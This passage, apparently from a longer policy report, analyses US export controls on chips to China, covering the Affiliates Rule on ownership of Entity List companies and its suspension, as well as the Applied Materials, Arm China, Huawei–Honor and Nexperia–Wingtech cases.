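Nvidia denied the rumour that it would spin off its China business, telling Global Times, "There is no basis whatsoever for any of these claims." Someone at the company may still have raised the idea, but there is little public evidence of a plan beyond the rumour. Nvidia did have a business in China to spin off, with nearly 4,000 staff and offices in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong, according to *Nvidia Denies Rumors of China Business Spin-Off* (zhangxinyue, 2025).

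Those offices have no factory, so the new company would have to buy chips or make its own. If it bought H200s from Nvidia, each shipment would be an export to a Chinese customer and would need a licence. If it wanted to make them itself, Nvidia would have to hand over the designs, which would also need a licence. The easier review policy of January 2026 would not apply to the designs, because it covers chips but not the technology behind them.

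The new company could instead design its own chips and order them from TSMC. The factory would still use American equipment, so an advanced chip would be subject to the regulations and would need a licence to be shipped to China. The foreign direct product rule also covers technology that a company headquartered in China has developed for producing chips, if US technology or software went into it. The design files the company sent to Taiwan could therefore be subject to US rules before the factory made anything.

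CFIUS reviews foreign investment coming into the United States, and here the money would be going out. Since 2 January 2025 the Treasury has also run an outbound investment programme, which requires Americans to report some investments in Chinese technology and forbids others. Forming a joint venture with a Chinese partner counts as an investment. Under the current rules, an American company may not form one that will design chips meeting the limits of 3A090.a, and must notify the Treasury if the venture will design less advanced chips. An outright sale for cash would fall outside the programme, because the American company would be disposing of an investment rather than making one.

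The programme is small but will probably last. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) report about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months. Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2025, and the Treasury is taking comments on new rules until 7 December 2026.

### Designs in Chinese hands

AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, came close to a spin-off of this kind before the AI chip controls existed. In 2016 it formed two joint ventures with a Chinese investment group called THATIC and licensed them the design of a server processor for $293 million plus royalties. AMD owned 51% of one venture and 30% of the other. The ventures adapted the design and sold the resulting processors in China under the name Hygon.

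AMD later said that it had briefed the Commerce and Defense departments from 2015 on, that no agency had objected, and that the Commerce Department had told it the technology was not restricted. No outbound investment programme existed at the time. In June 2019, BIS put THATIC and the joint companies on the Entity List, citing the military uses of supercomputers built by a related Chinese company, Sugon. AMD then stopped its support and did not transfer any later designs.

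A joint venture brought American processor designs into China legally, at a time when they needed no licence. The venture gave no protection once the American government changed its view, though the government could not take back what the Chinese engineers had already learned. Hygon sold shares on the Shanghai exchange in 2022 and still makes processors. The same deal for an AI chip today would need a licence for the designs, and the outbound investment rules would forbid AMD to form the venture.

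Arm went further and gave up control of its Chinese subsidiary. The British company, owned mostly by SoftBank of Japan, designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold 51% of the subsidiary, Arm China, to a group of investors for $775 million, and Chinese customers now get Arm's designs through Arm China. When Arm prepared to sell shares in New York in 2023, it told investors that neither it nor SoftBank controlled Arm China, which had supplied about a quarter of Arm's revenue. Arm had already discovered its lack of control when the head of Arm China stayed in charge for nearly two years after the board voted to dismiss him.

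Arm told the same investors that some of its fastest server designs exceeded limits in US and British export controls and needed a licence before delivery to customers in China. Arm still had to follow the US controls even though it had a British headquarters, a Japanese owner and a Chinese-controlled distributor in China. The argument for moving abroad leaves out that a chipmaker with a new home country has to follow that country's export controls as well as the American ones.

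### Production moved to Korea

Applied Materials, a Californian maker of chip factory equipment, remained American but moved part of its production. It had been building ion implanters in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipping them directly to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. On 25 September 2020, BIS told the company by letter that it now needed a licence to export to SMIC, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

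According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, Applied Materials had been preparing an alternative since the spring, and one manager now told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. After SMIC ordered a machine, workers in Gloucester partly built it and sent it to a subsidiary in South Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to finish it. The Korean staff completed and tested most of the modules and shipped them to China. One type of module was only stored in Korea before going on to China.

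The company's trade compliance staff believed that this work made the machines Korean under "substantial transformation", a test customs officials use to decide where a product comes from. They paid particular attention to the hours of labour in Korea. But the export regulations contain no such test. BIS concluded that the machines had been of US origin throughout, because production began in Massachusetts and the parts came from there. The de minimis rule did not apply, since it covers only foreign-made items.

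BIS counted 56 violations, two of them attempts, involving equipment worth about $126 million. Applied Materials admitted them and agreed to pay $252 million, twice the value of the goods. BIS (2026) says this is the most the law allows. Because the company settled, no court has tested BIS's view of what makes an item American.

That view also has limits. BIS stressed that little or nothing had reached Korea from outside the United States. In the same order, it accepted that the machines' outer enclosures and loading units, which came from Asia and went to SMIC through Singapore, were not subject to the regulations. An item really produced abroad can therefore fall outside BIS's authority, at least where no version of the foreign direct product rule covers it, but final assembly abroad from a kit of American parts is not enough to put an item outside it.

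### Foreign-owned factories in China

Ownership has made a large difference for one group of chipmakers, foreign companies with factories in China. Samsung makes memory chips in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes them in Wuxi and in Dalian, where it bought the factory from Intel. These plants need American equipment, so the October 2022 controls applied to them. BIS set a presumption of denial for equipment going to advanced factories with Chinese owners, but promised to judge applications for foreign-owned ones case by case.

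The two Korean companies did better. They received a one-year authorisation within days, and in October 2023 BIS gave their Chinese plants standing permission to receive equipment without individual licences. Rules issued that month also created a temporary general licence for companies headquartered in the United States or certain friendly countries, according to Covington. Both concessions depended on a company's nationality, so a Chinese competitor with the same machines could use neither.

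BIS withdrew the standing permission at the end of 2025. It said it intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not to let them expand or upgrade. The companies obtained annual approvals for 2026. The plants' ownership therefore brought better terms for as long as the government chose to offer them.

Samsung and SK Hynix got better treatment as buyers of equipment, so their case does not support the argument about sellers. Any company selling them the equipment needed permission, whatever its nationality. If Samsung sold the Xi'an plant to a Chinese group, the plant would probably lose its supply of American machines, even though the building and its products would be the same.

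### What is left of the argument

A chip would fall outside the US rules if it never entered the United States, contained no more than the permitted share of controlled US content and came from a factory that didn't use the relevant American technology. The seller's nationality would not matter, apart from the restrictions on US persons. No leading factory operates without that technology today. Even ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, uses light sources that its subsidiary develops in San Diego. If Nvidia moved abroad, it would therefore also need a new manufacturing chain to sell freely.

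BIS may also be unable to enforce the rules as widely as they apply on paper. In May 2025 the agency warned that companies using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US law, because the chips had probably been designed or made with US technology and without the necessary licences. Huawei kept selling them in China. It had Chinese factories to make its chips, and BIS had little left to threaten it with because it was already on the Entity List.

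Most chipmakers have more to lose. BIS attached a suspended denial order to both the Seagate and the Applied Materials settlements. If BIS activated such an order, the company could no longer take part in exports from the United States, and others could not supply it with US-origin goods for export or service its American equipment. A foreign chipmaker that depends on American machines, spare parts and design software has good reason to avoid such an order, even if it has no California office that US authorities could search. The threat weakens as the company finds other suppliers.

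American officials therefore prefer that allied governments impose their own controls, and the regulations include an incentive to do so. Certain lithography machines are denied any de minimis allowance, but not if the country they come from already controls them. BIS's *De minimis U.S. content* records that Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023. A Japanese company is then subject to Japanese inspectors and courts, which can act against it far more easily than BIS can.

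Moving a chipmaker to a country whose government disliked the US controls could matter in a way the original argument overlooks, because that government might refuse to help enforce them or even order the company to keep delivering. The company would still need a US licence for its sales to China. Under the US regulations, complying with them does not excuse anyone from foreign law, so the company might have to choose which government to disobey.

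## When the customer belongs to a listed company

Changing owners doesn't help a chipmaker, but it sometimes helps a customer, most clearly one whose parent is on the Entity List. Under the rules in force in December 2026, an unlisted subsidiary can often buy what its parent cannot, because the listing covers only the company it names. BIS closed this gap with the Affiliates Rule in September 2025 but reopened it six weeks later as part of a trade truce with China.

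### What a listing does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published the Entity List since February 1997, at first to warn exporters about buyers that might pass goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have widened since then. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury can now list a foreign company, university or individual if it has reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the Affiliates Rule.

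Each entry states which items need a licence and how officials will review the application. Many entries cover everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including ordinary office computers, and the usual review policy is a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025) explain that an exporter needs the licence even if the listed company is only the purchasing agent or freight forwarder. A listing does not freeze the company's money or forbid Americans to buy from it, and the list contains no US companies.

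A Chinese company needs a licence for an H200 whether or not it is listed. A listing makes that licence harder to get, because officials apply the review policy in the company's entry. The listing matters more for goods that other Chinese companies can buy without a licence, such as most server processors, ordinary memory and the slowest AI chips. Data centres also need many of these goods.

### Why subsidiaries could still buy

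For most of the list's history, BIS applied a "legally distinct" standard. Under this standard, the restrictions cover a listed company's branches and operating divisions because they are part of the company. The restrictions do not cover a separately incorporated subsidiary, which is its own legal person, unless BIS lists it too. The same goes for sister companies and for the parent of a listed subsidiary.

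If an exporter knows that its customer is an affiliate of a listed company, BIS still expects it to check that the goods will not end up with that company. Selling to a subsidiary that acts as an agent, front or shell for its listed parent is likely to break the law. But whether a subsidiary is acting in that way depends on what it does with the goods, which the exporter may have no way of seeing.

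BIS could also list the affiliates one at a time. When it listed Huawei in May 2019, it named 68 of them, according to Mondaq's *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses*, and it added 46 that August and 38 a year later. A company can register a new subsidiary much faster than a committee of government departments can list one. Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, complained of "how easy it can be" for a listed company to set one up. Kharon (2025), a firm that sells ownership data, published his remarks shortly before the rule came out.

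The main subsidiary of Inspur, one of the world's largest server makers, stayed unlisted for two years after its parent was listed. BIS listed the parent, Inspur Group, in March 2023 for acquiring American goods in support of China's military modernisation. The subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information, ran the group's main server business and was a separate company with its own shares on the Shenzhen exchange, so American suppliers could still sell it whatever an ordinary Chinese company could buy. BIS listed it in March 2025, along with five other Inspur subsidiaries, one of them in Taiwan.

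### The Treasury's older rule

The US Treasury had dealt with the same problem in its financial sanctions. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people and companies whose American property is frozen and with whom Americans may not do business. Under its 50% rule, these restrictions also apply to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if that company is not on the list. Since August 2014, the Treasury has added together the stakes of different sanctioned owners to determine whether they reach 50%.

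BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury's rule, arguing that exporters already had to trace ownership to comply with that rule. A company that falls under the Treasury's rule loses access to American banks and to nearly all dealings with Americans, whereas one under the BIS rule needs a licence for certain goods but can otherwise trade as before.

### How the Affiliates Rule counts ownership

The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was published in the Federal Register the next day. It extends an Entity List entry to any foreign company in which listed parties own at least 50%, so it covers an equal joint venture with a listed partner. Owners on BIS's list of military end users also count, as do some of those under Treasury sanctions. Owners that appear only on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies do not count, as the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025)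 notes.

Suppose two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a server maker in Shenzhen. Together they hold 55%, so the server maker is restricted even though neither owner has a majority. It is subject to the stricter owner's terms, whatever the size of that owner's stake. If the 30% owner's entry allows case-by-case review and the 25% owner's entry sets a presumption of denial, applications to supply the server maker face a presumption of denial.

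Even a small stake held by a listed company can therefore subject a customer to that company's restrictions. Huawei is subject to the special foreign direct product rule that cut it off from foreign chip factories in 2020. If Huawei owned 10% of a company and another listed firm owned 40%, their combined stake would reach 50%, and Huawei's version of that rule would apply to the whole company.

Indirect ownership counts too, but BIS does not multiply the percentages along the chain. If a listed company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 50% of a data-centre operator, the listed company's economic share of the operator is only 30%. But the holding company is restricted because 60% is above the 50% threshold, so its whole 50% stake counts and the operator is restricted too. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Issues New Guidance on Entities Owned by Blocked Persons* calls the Treasury's version of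 this rule a "light switch" because each company in the chain is treated as either fully restricted or not restricted at all.

The switch can also give the opposite result. If the listed company owned 49% of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the operator, the listed company's economic share of the operator would be 49%, much more than in the first chain. But the Treasury doesn't count a stake held through a company in which the listed company owns less than 50%. BIS modelled its guidelines on the Treasury's, so the operator would presumably be free to buy.

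A small sale of shares can have the same effect. Sayari's *BIS50* (2025), a set of case studies from another seller of ownership data, describes Latamfiberhome, an Ecuadorian cable company. Fiberhome, a Chinese company that BIS listed in 2020, owns 51% of it, and a local partner owns the other 49%. If Fiberhome sold 2% of the shares to an unlisted buyer, its stake would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer apply, even if the managers and customers stayed the same. Selling 1% would not be enough, because Fiberhome would still own half. Selling the 2% to another listed company would not work either, because BIS would add the two stakes together.

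If a listed company owned 49% of the customer, the exporter would still have to treat the stake as a warning sign. BIS says the same applies to shared board members and other significant ties to a listed company. The exporter must look more closely at where the goods are going, but it needs no licence if it finds nothing wrong. The committee can still list such a customer by name.

The rule treats a listed party's stake of unknown size more strictly than a known minority stake. An exporter that knows a listed party owns part of its customer must find out how much. If it cannot, it must apply for a licence unless an exception covers the sale. An exporter that did not know about the listed owner can still be liable, because the rule imposes strict liability, but its ignorance affects the size of the penalty.

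The rule also extended each listing to the company's own offices in other countries. BIS gave the example of a listed Chinese company's sales office in Malaysia, which the old standard had covered only if the goods were meant for China. The rule did not restrict US companies with listed owners. It would therefore not have applied to Aivres, a California server company with ties to Inspur, though Aivres needs the same licences as any other exporter when it ships abroad.

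### When a sale of shares is a sham

A fixed ownership threshold gives owners a reason to reduce their stakes to just below it. On 1 October 2025, two days after BIS announced the rule, one businessman transferred all his shares in a company to two associates in equal parts, according to Kharon. The timing suggests he was responding to the rule, but does not prove it.

The Treasury has more experience with such transfers. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm that had managed money for the sanctioned Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov, about $216 million. GVA's defence was a legal opinion that Kerimov owned less than half of the entity making the investment. The Treasury rejected it because GVA's managers knew from their own dealings that he still had an interest in the entity. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* (2026) describes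 this case and the guidance on sham transactions that followed in March 2026. Signs of a sham include a price that makes no commercial sense, a buyer close to the seller, a sale shortly before or after the sanctions, and a former owner who still takes part in decisions.

The Treasury's guidance does not bind BIS. It relies on the concept of a property interest, which the Affiliates Rule does not use. BIS would have to show that the company was acting as a front for the listed party or, more simply, list the company itself. An exporter can still use the signs in the guidance to judge whether a divestment is real.

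### Suspension in a trade truce

The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview on 30 October 2025. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, noted this with some surprise because the rule belonged to BIS. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, around the same time. China agreed to suspend the restrictions on rare earths and permanent magnets that it had announced on 9 October, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). Rare earths are metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and China dominates their processing.

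The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the rule from the regulations on 10 November 2025 and set it to return automatically a year later. Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) confirms that the legally distinct standard applies again in the meantime. Just before the year was up, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. It gave no reason, but China extended its own suspension of measures against 11 US companies for two months, starting the same week. Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) links the Chinese extension to trade talks in September.

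The rule will take effect again in January unless BIS acts again. A supplier that signs a contract in December with the unlisted subsidiary of a listed company may need a licence by the time the goods are ready.

BIS largely stopped adding Chinese companies by name during the truce. By June 2026 it had not updated the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade, according to Zawya's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. The committee had approved listings for DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held them back to avoid friction with Beijing. During those months the government used neither of its ways to reach the subsidiaries of listed companies. In November 2026 it listed seven Southeast Asian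 companies, including Megaspeed, a buyer of Nvidia chips, according to International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026).

### How many companies the rule would cover

BIS has not published a count of the companies affected. The available estimates come from firms that sell the screening tools exporters would need, and these firms have an interest in high estimates.

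WireScreen (2025), which collects data on Chinese companies, gives the most detailed account. Its ownership records as of 18 October 2025 showed more than 20,000 Chinese companies in which listed or sanctioned parties held 50% or more, alone or together, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. But the total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, so the number still able to buy anything is smaller. WireScreen also found that only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary that met the 50% threshold.

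Kharon's estimate covers the whole world and is vaguer. Kharon started with the 3,396 parties then on the Entity List and found "thousands" of majority-owned subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were linked to Russian and Chinese companies, but hundreds were in places such as the European Union, Singapore and Japan. Sayari gives a figure of "tens of thousands" without explaining how it got there. The three estimates are compatible, but the most they firmly support is a total in the thousands.

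BIS expected the rule to produce only 245 more licence applications a year, far fewer than WireScreen's 20,000 companies. Many of those companies probably buy nothing from American suppliers, and some suppliers would drop a customer rather than apply for a licence they expected BIS to refuse.

### Huawei sells Honor

Huawei sold a whole business rather than just reducing its stake. By the autumn of 2020, it could no longer get the chips it needed for its phones, and on 17 November it announced the sale of Honor, its brand of cheaper phones. Huawei (2020) said that it would keep no shares in the new company and take no part in running it. Honor had revenue of about 90 billion yuan in 2019 and a net profit of more than 6 billion, according to Global Times.

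The buyer was a new company called Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology, which Fortune (2020) describes as a consortium of more than 30 suppliers and sellers of Honor phones, some backed by the Shenzhen city government. The state's role was larger than this suggests. CSIS's *Huawei, HONOR, and China's Evolving State Capitalist Tool Kit* found that two state-backed investors set up the buyer in September, and that one of them held 98.6% of it before selling to a mixed group of state and private shareholders.

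The sale restored Honor's access to chips and software. In January 2021 Honor said it had agreements with suppliers including Qualcomm, Intel, AMD, Micron, Microsoft, Samsung and SK Hynix, and that summer it released phones with Qualcomm processors and Google's apps. Huawei still couldn't use Qualcomm's 5G chips or Google's apps in its own phones.

In August 2021, 14 Republicans in the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department to put Honor on the Entity List, arguing that Huawei had sold it to escape the export controls. The Washington Post reported the following month that officials from the Pentagon and the Energy Department supported a listing, while those from Commerce and State opposed one. A listing requires a majority, so the tie kept Honor off the list. BIS had still not listed the company when it wrote the Affiliates Rule four years later.

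Under the Treasury's later guidance, the evidence that the sale was real is mixed. Huawei sold under pressure from the controls, to businesses that already depended on Honor. But the price reported in the press, about 100 billion yuan or some 16 times Honor's annual profit, is plausible for a real sale, and there is no public evidence that Honor has passed chips back to Huawei. The Affiliates Rule would not have changed the outcome, because Huawei's stake fell to zero. The stakes held by the city of Shenzhen would not have counted, because the city is not a listed party.

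### The server business

A year later Huawei sold a business much closer to AI, its x86 servers. These run on the kind of processors that Intel and AMD design, and Huawei could not keep making them without those companies' chips. In the autumn of 2021 it moved the business into a new company, xFusion, and in November it transferred its shares to a buyer backed by the Henan provincial government. Huawei kept the business making servers with its own processors.

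xFusion was soon an Intel customer, and its 2023 range of servers used that year's new Intel processors. Like Honor, it was still off the Entity List in September 2025. For BIS the two sales were legally alike, but a server maker can do more for Chinese AI than a phone brand, because AI chips are of little use without servers to put them in.

Qualcomm's phone chips and most of Intel's server processors need no licence for an ordinary Chinese buyer, so Huawei's ownership was the main obstacle to buying them, and the two sales removed it. But xFusion still needed a licence for an H100 after it changed owners, as did every other server maker in China.

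### The case for an ownership line and the case against

The 50% rule helps mainly by making evasion more expensive. Under the legally distinct standard, a listed company can register a subsidiary for a small fee, keep all the profits and control, and go on buying until BIS notices. Under the 50% rule, it has to give up more than half of the business to owners who are not on the list. Huawei had to sell Honor, which brought in 8% to 9% of its revenue, to free it from Huawei's listing. The rule also covers a subsidiary from the day it is registered, without another vote.

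Exporters object that they have to do the government's research. Before the rule, they could compare a customer's name with the government's Consolidated Screening List. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* points out that this check is no longer enough, and that BIS has not explained how much research an exporter must do when nothing about a customer looks suspicious. BIS is right that many exporters already trace owners for the Treasury, but a small company that sells components to hundreds of Chinese factories may never have needed to trace owners on that scale.

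An exporter may also be unable to find out who owns a customer. Private companies in many countries publish little about their shareholders, and several Chinese corporate databases have restricted access from abroad in recent years. The duty to apply for a licence when ownership is unclear protects against concealment, but it penalises honest buyers in countries with poor records in the same way as buyers that are hiding something.

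The ownership rule also missed companies that listed parties controlled without owning half, as BIS confirmed while the rule was in force. Inspur Group, for example, holds only about a third of the server maker Inspur Electronic Information. That stake alone would not have brought the server maker under the rule, and BIS would still have had to list it by name. A lower threshold, on which BIS invited comments, would catch more such companies, but exporters would have to trace many more minority stakes. A test of control would be even harder for outsiders to apply.

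Retaliation has been the most influential objection so far. Ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China announced rare-earth restrictions that included their own 50% test for the subsidiaries of foreign companies on Chinese control lists. The American rule was not the only cause, since the two governments were already in a wider trade dispute, but its suspension became part of the settlement. BIS restored the legally distinct standard in November 2025 without withdrawing its September conclusion that the standard did not adequately protect national security.

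## Nexperia, a chipmaker owned by a listed Chinese company

The Affiliates Rule also covered Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, because it belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Within a week of the rule taking effect, the Dutch government, a Dutch court and the Chinese government had intervened in Nexperia's business, and its customers were soon short of chips.

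Nexperia makes transistors, diodes and other simple parts, mostly for cars, which a Dutch newspaper called the "salt and pepper" of chips, according to Carter (2025), in *Chipmaker Nexperia says banned from exporting from China*. These are not AI chips, and an ordinary Chinese customer needs no US licence to buy them. The case therefore cannot show whether a foreign-owned maker of advanced chips could sell freely to China, since an H200 would need a licence whoever owned its maker. It does show that a listed owner can put a chipmaker's supplies at risk, and that other governments can stop sales that US law allows.

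### A Dutch company with a listed parent

Nexperia was once part of Philips, the Dutch electronics group. Wingtech bought it in stages between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech's founder and controlling shareholder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

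Nexperia had already lost a factory because of its Chinese ownership. In 2022 the British government blocked its takeover of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip plant in Wales, after the deal had gone through. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that in late 2023 Nexperia's management asked the Dutch economics ministry for help in gaining recognition as a Dutch company. *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (Dutch News, 2025) describes the managers' plan for an independent supervisory board, a Western shareholder and eventually a stock exchange listing. Zhang rejected the plan as "unacceptable".

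BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, citing the risk that Wingtech would divert goods to China's military (Morgan Lewis, *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures*, 2025). The listing did not restrict Nexperia, a separate company that Wingtech owned outright, until the Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Nexperia said it had a 60-day grace period and had prepared for the change. It also called the measures "too broad and too heavy-handed" (van Gerven, *Nexperia hit by expanded US restrictions*, 2025).

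The rule restricted what Nexperia could buy. American suppliers would have needed a licence to send it controlled equipment, software or technology, but American carmakers could still have bought its transistors. Without spare parts and software, Nexperia would eventually have had less to sell, but BIS suspended the rule before the grace period ran out. Decisions in the Netherlands and China caused the interruptions that customers experienced.

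### The Dutch order and the American warning

On 30 September 2025, a day after the US rule took effect, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act. This 1952 law lets the government secure supplies of vital goods in an emergency, and no minister had used it before. Under the order, Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide could not make changes to their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, but ordinary production could continue.

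Karremans explained his reasons in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). He wrote that Zhang had been improperly moving production equipment, money and know-how to a foreign company that Zhang controlled outside the Nexperia group. He said there were also plans to close or shrink the European sites once enough had been moved. Karremans feared that Europe would lose its supply of these simple chips. He denied that the state had taken over the company, saying his role was to review decisions and stop harmful ones. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the Act sets no criteria for using these powers, which seems to leave the minister wide discretion.

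The Entity List does not appear in these reasons, but US officials had raised Zhang's position with the Dutch government months earlier. According to minutes quoted in court papers, officials from the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation discussed how Nexperia might gain an exemption at a meeting on 12 June 2025, and thought it "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced".

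Karremans told members of parliament that no other country had put pressure on him. The minutes and the timing strongly suggest that the American rule played some part in Dutch thinking, and the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that the Netherlands was seeking an exemption for Nexperia. None of this proves that Washington asked for the order, and in any case a court, not the order, removed Zhang from office.

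### The court suspends the chief executive

On 1 October several of Nexperia's directors went to the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run. The court suspended Zhang the same day. On 7 October, after hearing all sides, it kept the suspension in place, appointed an outside director with a decisive vote and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

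The judges' main concern was a conflict of interest. Zhang controlled WSS, a Shanghai company that makes wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. According to the judgment, he had Nexperia order up to $200 million of wafers from WSS in 2025, although it needed only $70 million to $80 million worth. The court said Nexperia was in effect "ordering scrap". Zhang had also transferred authority over the company's bank accounts from finance managers to people with no financial experience. The court said this bordered on recklessness.

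The US rule mattered here too, though less directly. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation. Its summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, refers to signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions, without consulting colleagues, and had stopped keeping to agreements with the economics ministry. These signs are grounds for an investigation, and the court has not yet ruled on whether there was mismanagement. The summary also says that the minister's order played no role in the court's decision.

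Wingtech appealed in November 2025, arguing that the court had acted "in a single day" and that the state's involvement had made the process unfair, according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. It has since accused the court's appointees of discriminating against Chinese investors.

### China's export ban

Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester made most of its wafers, and plants in Asia cut the wafers into chips, then packaged and tested them. About 70% of the company's shipments came from one plant in the southern Chinese city of Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

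On 4 October the Chinese commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts. In practice, each delivery abroad needed a Chinese licence. Karremans told parliament that delays and uncertainty over these licences caused shortages and stopped production at some companies. Honda, for instance, halted a car plant in Mexico in late October. The *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, called the Dutch intervention "robbery in legal disguise".

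On 26 October the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying the plant's managers had not paid on the agreed terms. Zhang (2026) reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* that the head of the Chinese unit later gave a different account, saying the factory had orders and customers but nothing to process.

The governments soon backed down. On 1 November the United States and China announced that exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants would resume, and companies could apply to Beijing for exemptions. The US suspended the Affiliates Rule nine days later. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order, saying that China appeared to be approving exports. Nexperia still had to tell him if it moved equipment or know-how between its sites. In a debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, a member from the Volt party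 accepted that the government had needed to act but criticised the "messy" way it had done so.

### One company becomes two

Nexperia remained split after the governments withdrew their measures. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech could not vote its shares, and the managers in China no longer took instructions from the head office in Nijmegen. By 2026 the Chinese unit could not get European wafers, and the Dutch company could not use the plants in Dongguan and Wuxi.

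The Chinese unit found new suppliers in China. It began small-batch production on Chinese 12-inch wafers in March 2026, and in August it said it had complete Chinese supply chains for logic chips and for power transistors known as MOSFETs, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). A 12-inch wafer yields more than twice as many chips as an 8-inch wafer. The unit also cut some prices.

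These are the company's own statements, and its figures suggest that output was still well below its level before the dispute. It said it had delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months. Nexperia had previously shipped about 110 billion parts a year. If 70% of those came from Dongguan, the Chinese unit was delivering a little over half as many as before.

The Dutch company lost more at first. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts its 2025 revenue at $2.04 billion. It has since added capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hired outside manufacturers. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports revenue of $389 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 9.3% on the previous quarter. That is about three-quarters of the quarterly average for 2025, when the group still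 included the Chinese plants for most of the year. Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, says some customers now come to Nexperia because they want a supply chain independent of China.

Wingtech has fared worst. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 fell 93% from a year earlier, to 2.1 billion yuan, and it made a loss. The dispute explains only part of the fall, because Wingtech had also sold most of its electronics assembly business in 2025.

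### Rival courts

In May 2026 Wingtech asked a court in Dongguan to award it 8 billion yuan in damages and restore its control of Nexperia. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reports that the court later froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment business, along with Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had never meant to harm Wingtech's shareholders and had gone to court in Amsterdam only to stop severe mismanagement.

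In November Nexperia brought its own $2 billion claim in Amsterdam against Wingtech, Zhang and two of the Chinese Nexperia companies. It alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a competing supply chain. The Chinese unit describes that supply chain as a way to protect customers after the Dutch side cut off its wafers. Wingtech called the allegations one-sided and said it had not yet received a formal summons, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

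The Enterprise Chamber went further on 11 November and ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan, including a demand to receive all of Nexperia's shares free of charge if the Dutch investigation went ahead. Wingtech may not obstruct Nexperia's partnerships or financing, and it needs written consent from the court's appointees to approach potential investors. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the fines for disobeying can total €300 million.

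Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no legal effect in China. In practice, Dutch bailiffs cannot enforce it against the Dongguan plant or its managers. The Dutch court can still put pressure on Wingtech through its assets and shares in Europe, and the Dongguan court can likewise apply pressure through Nexperia's assets in China.

### What a new investor could solve

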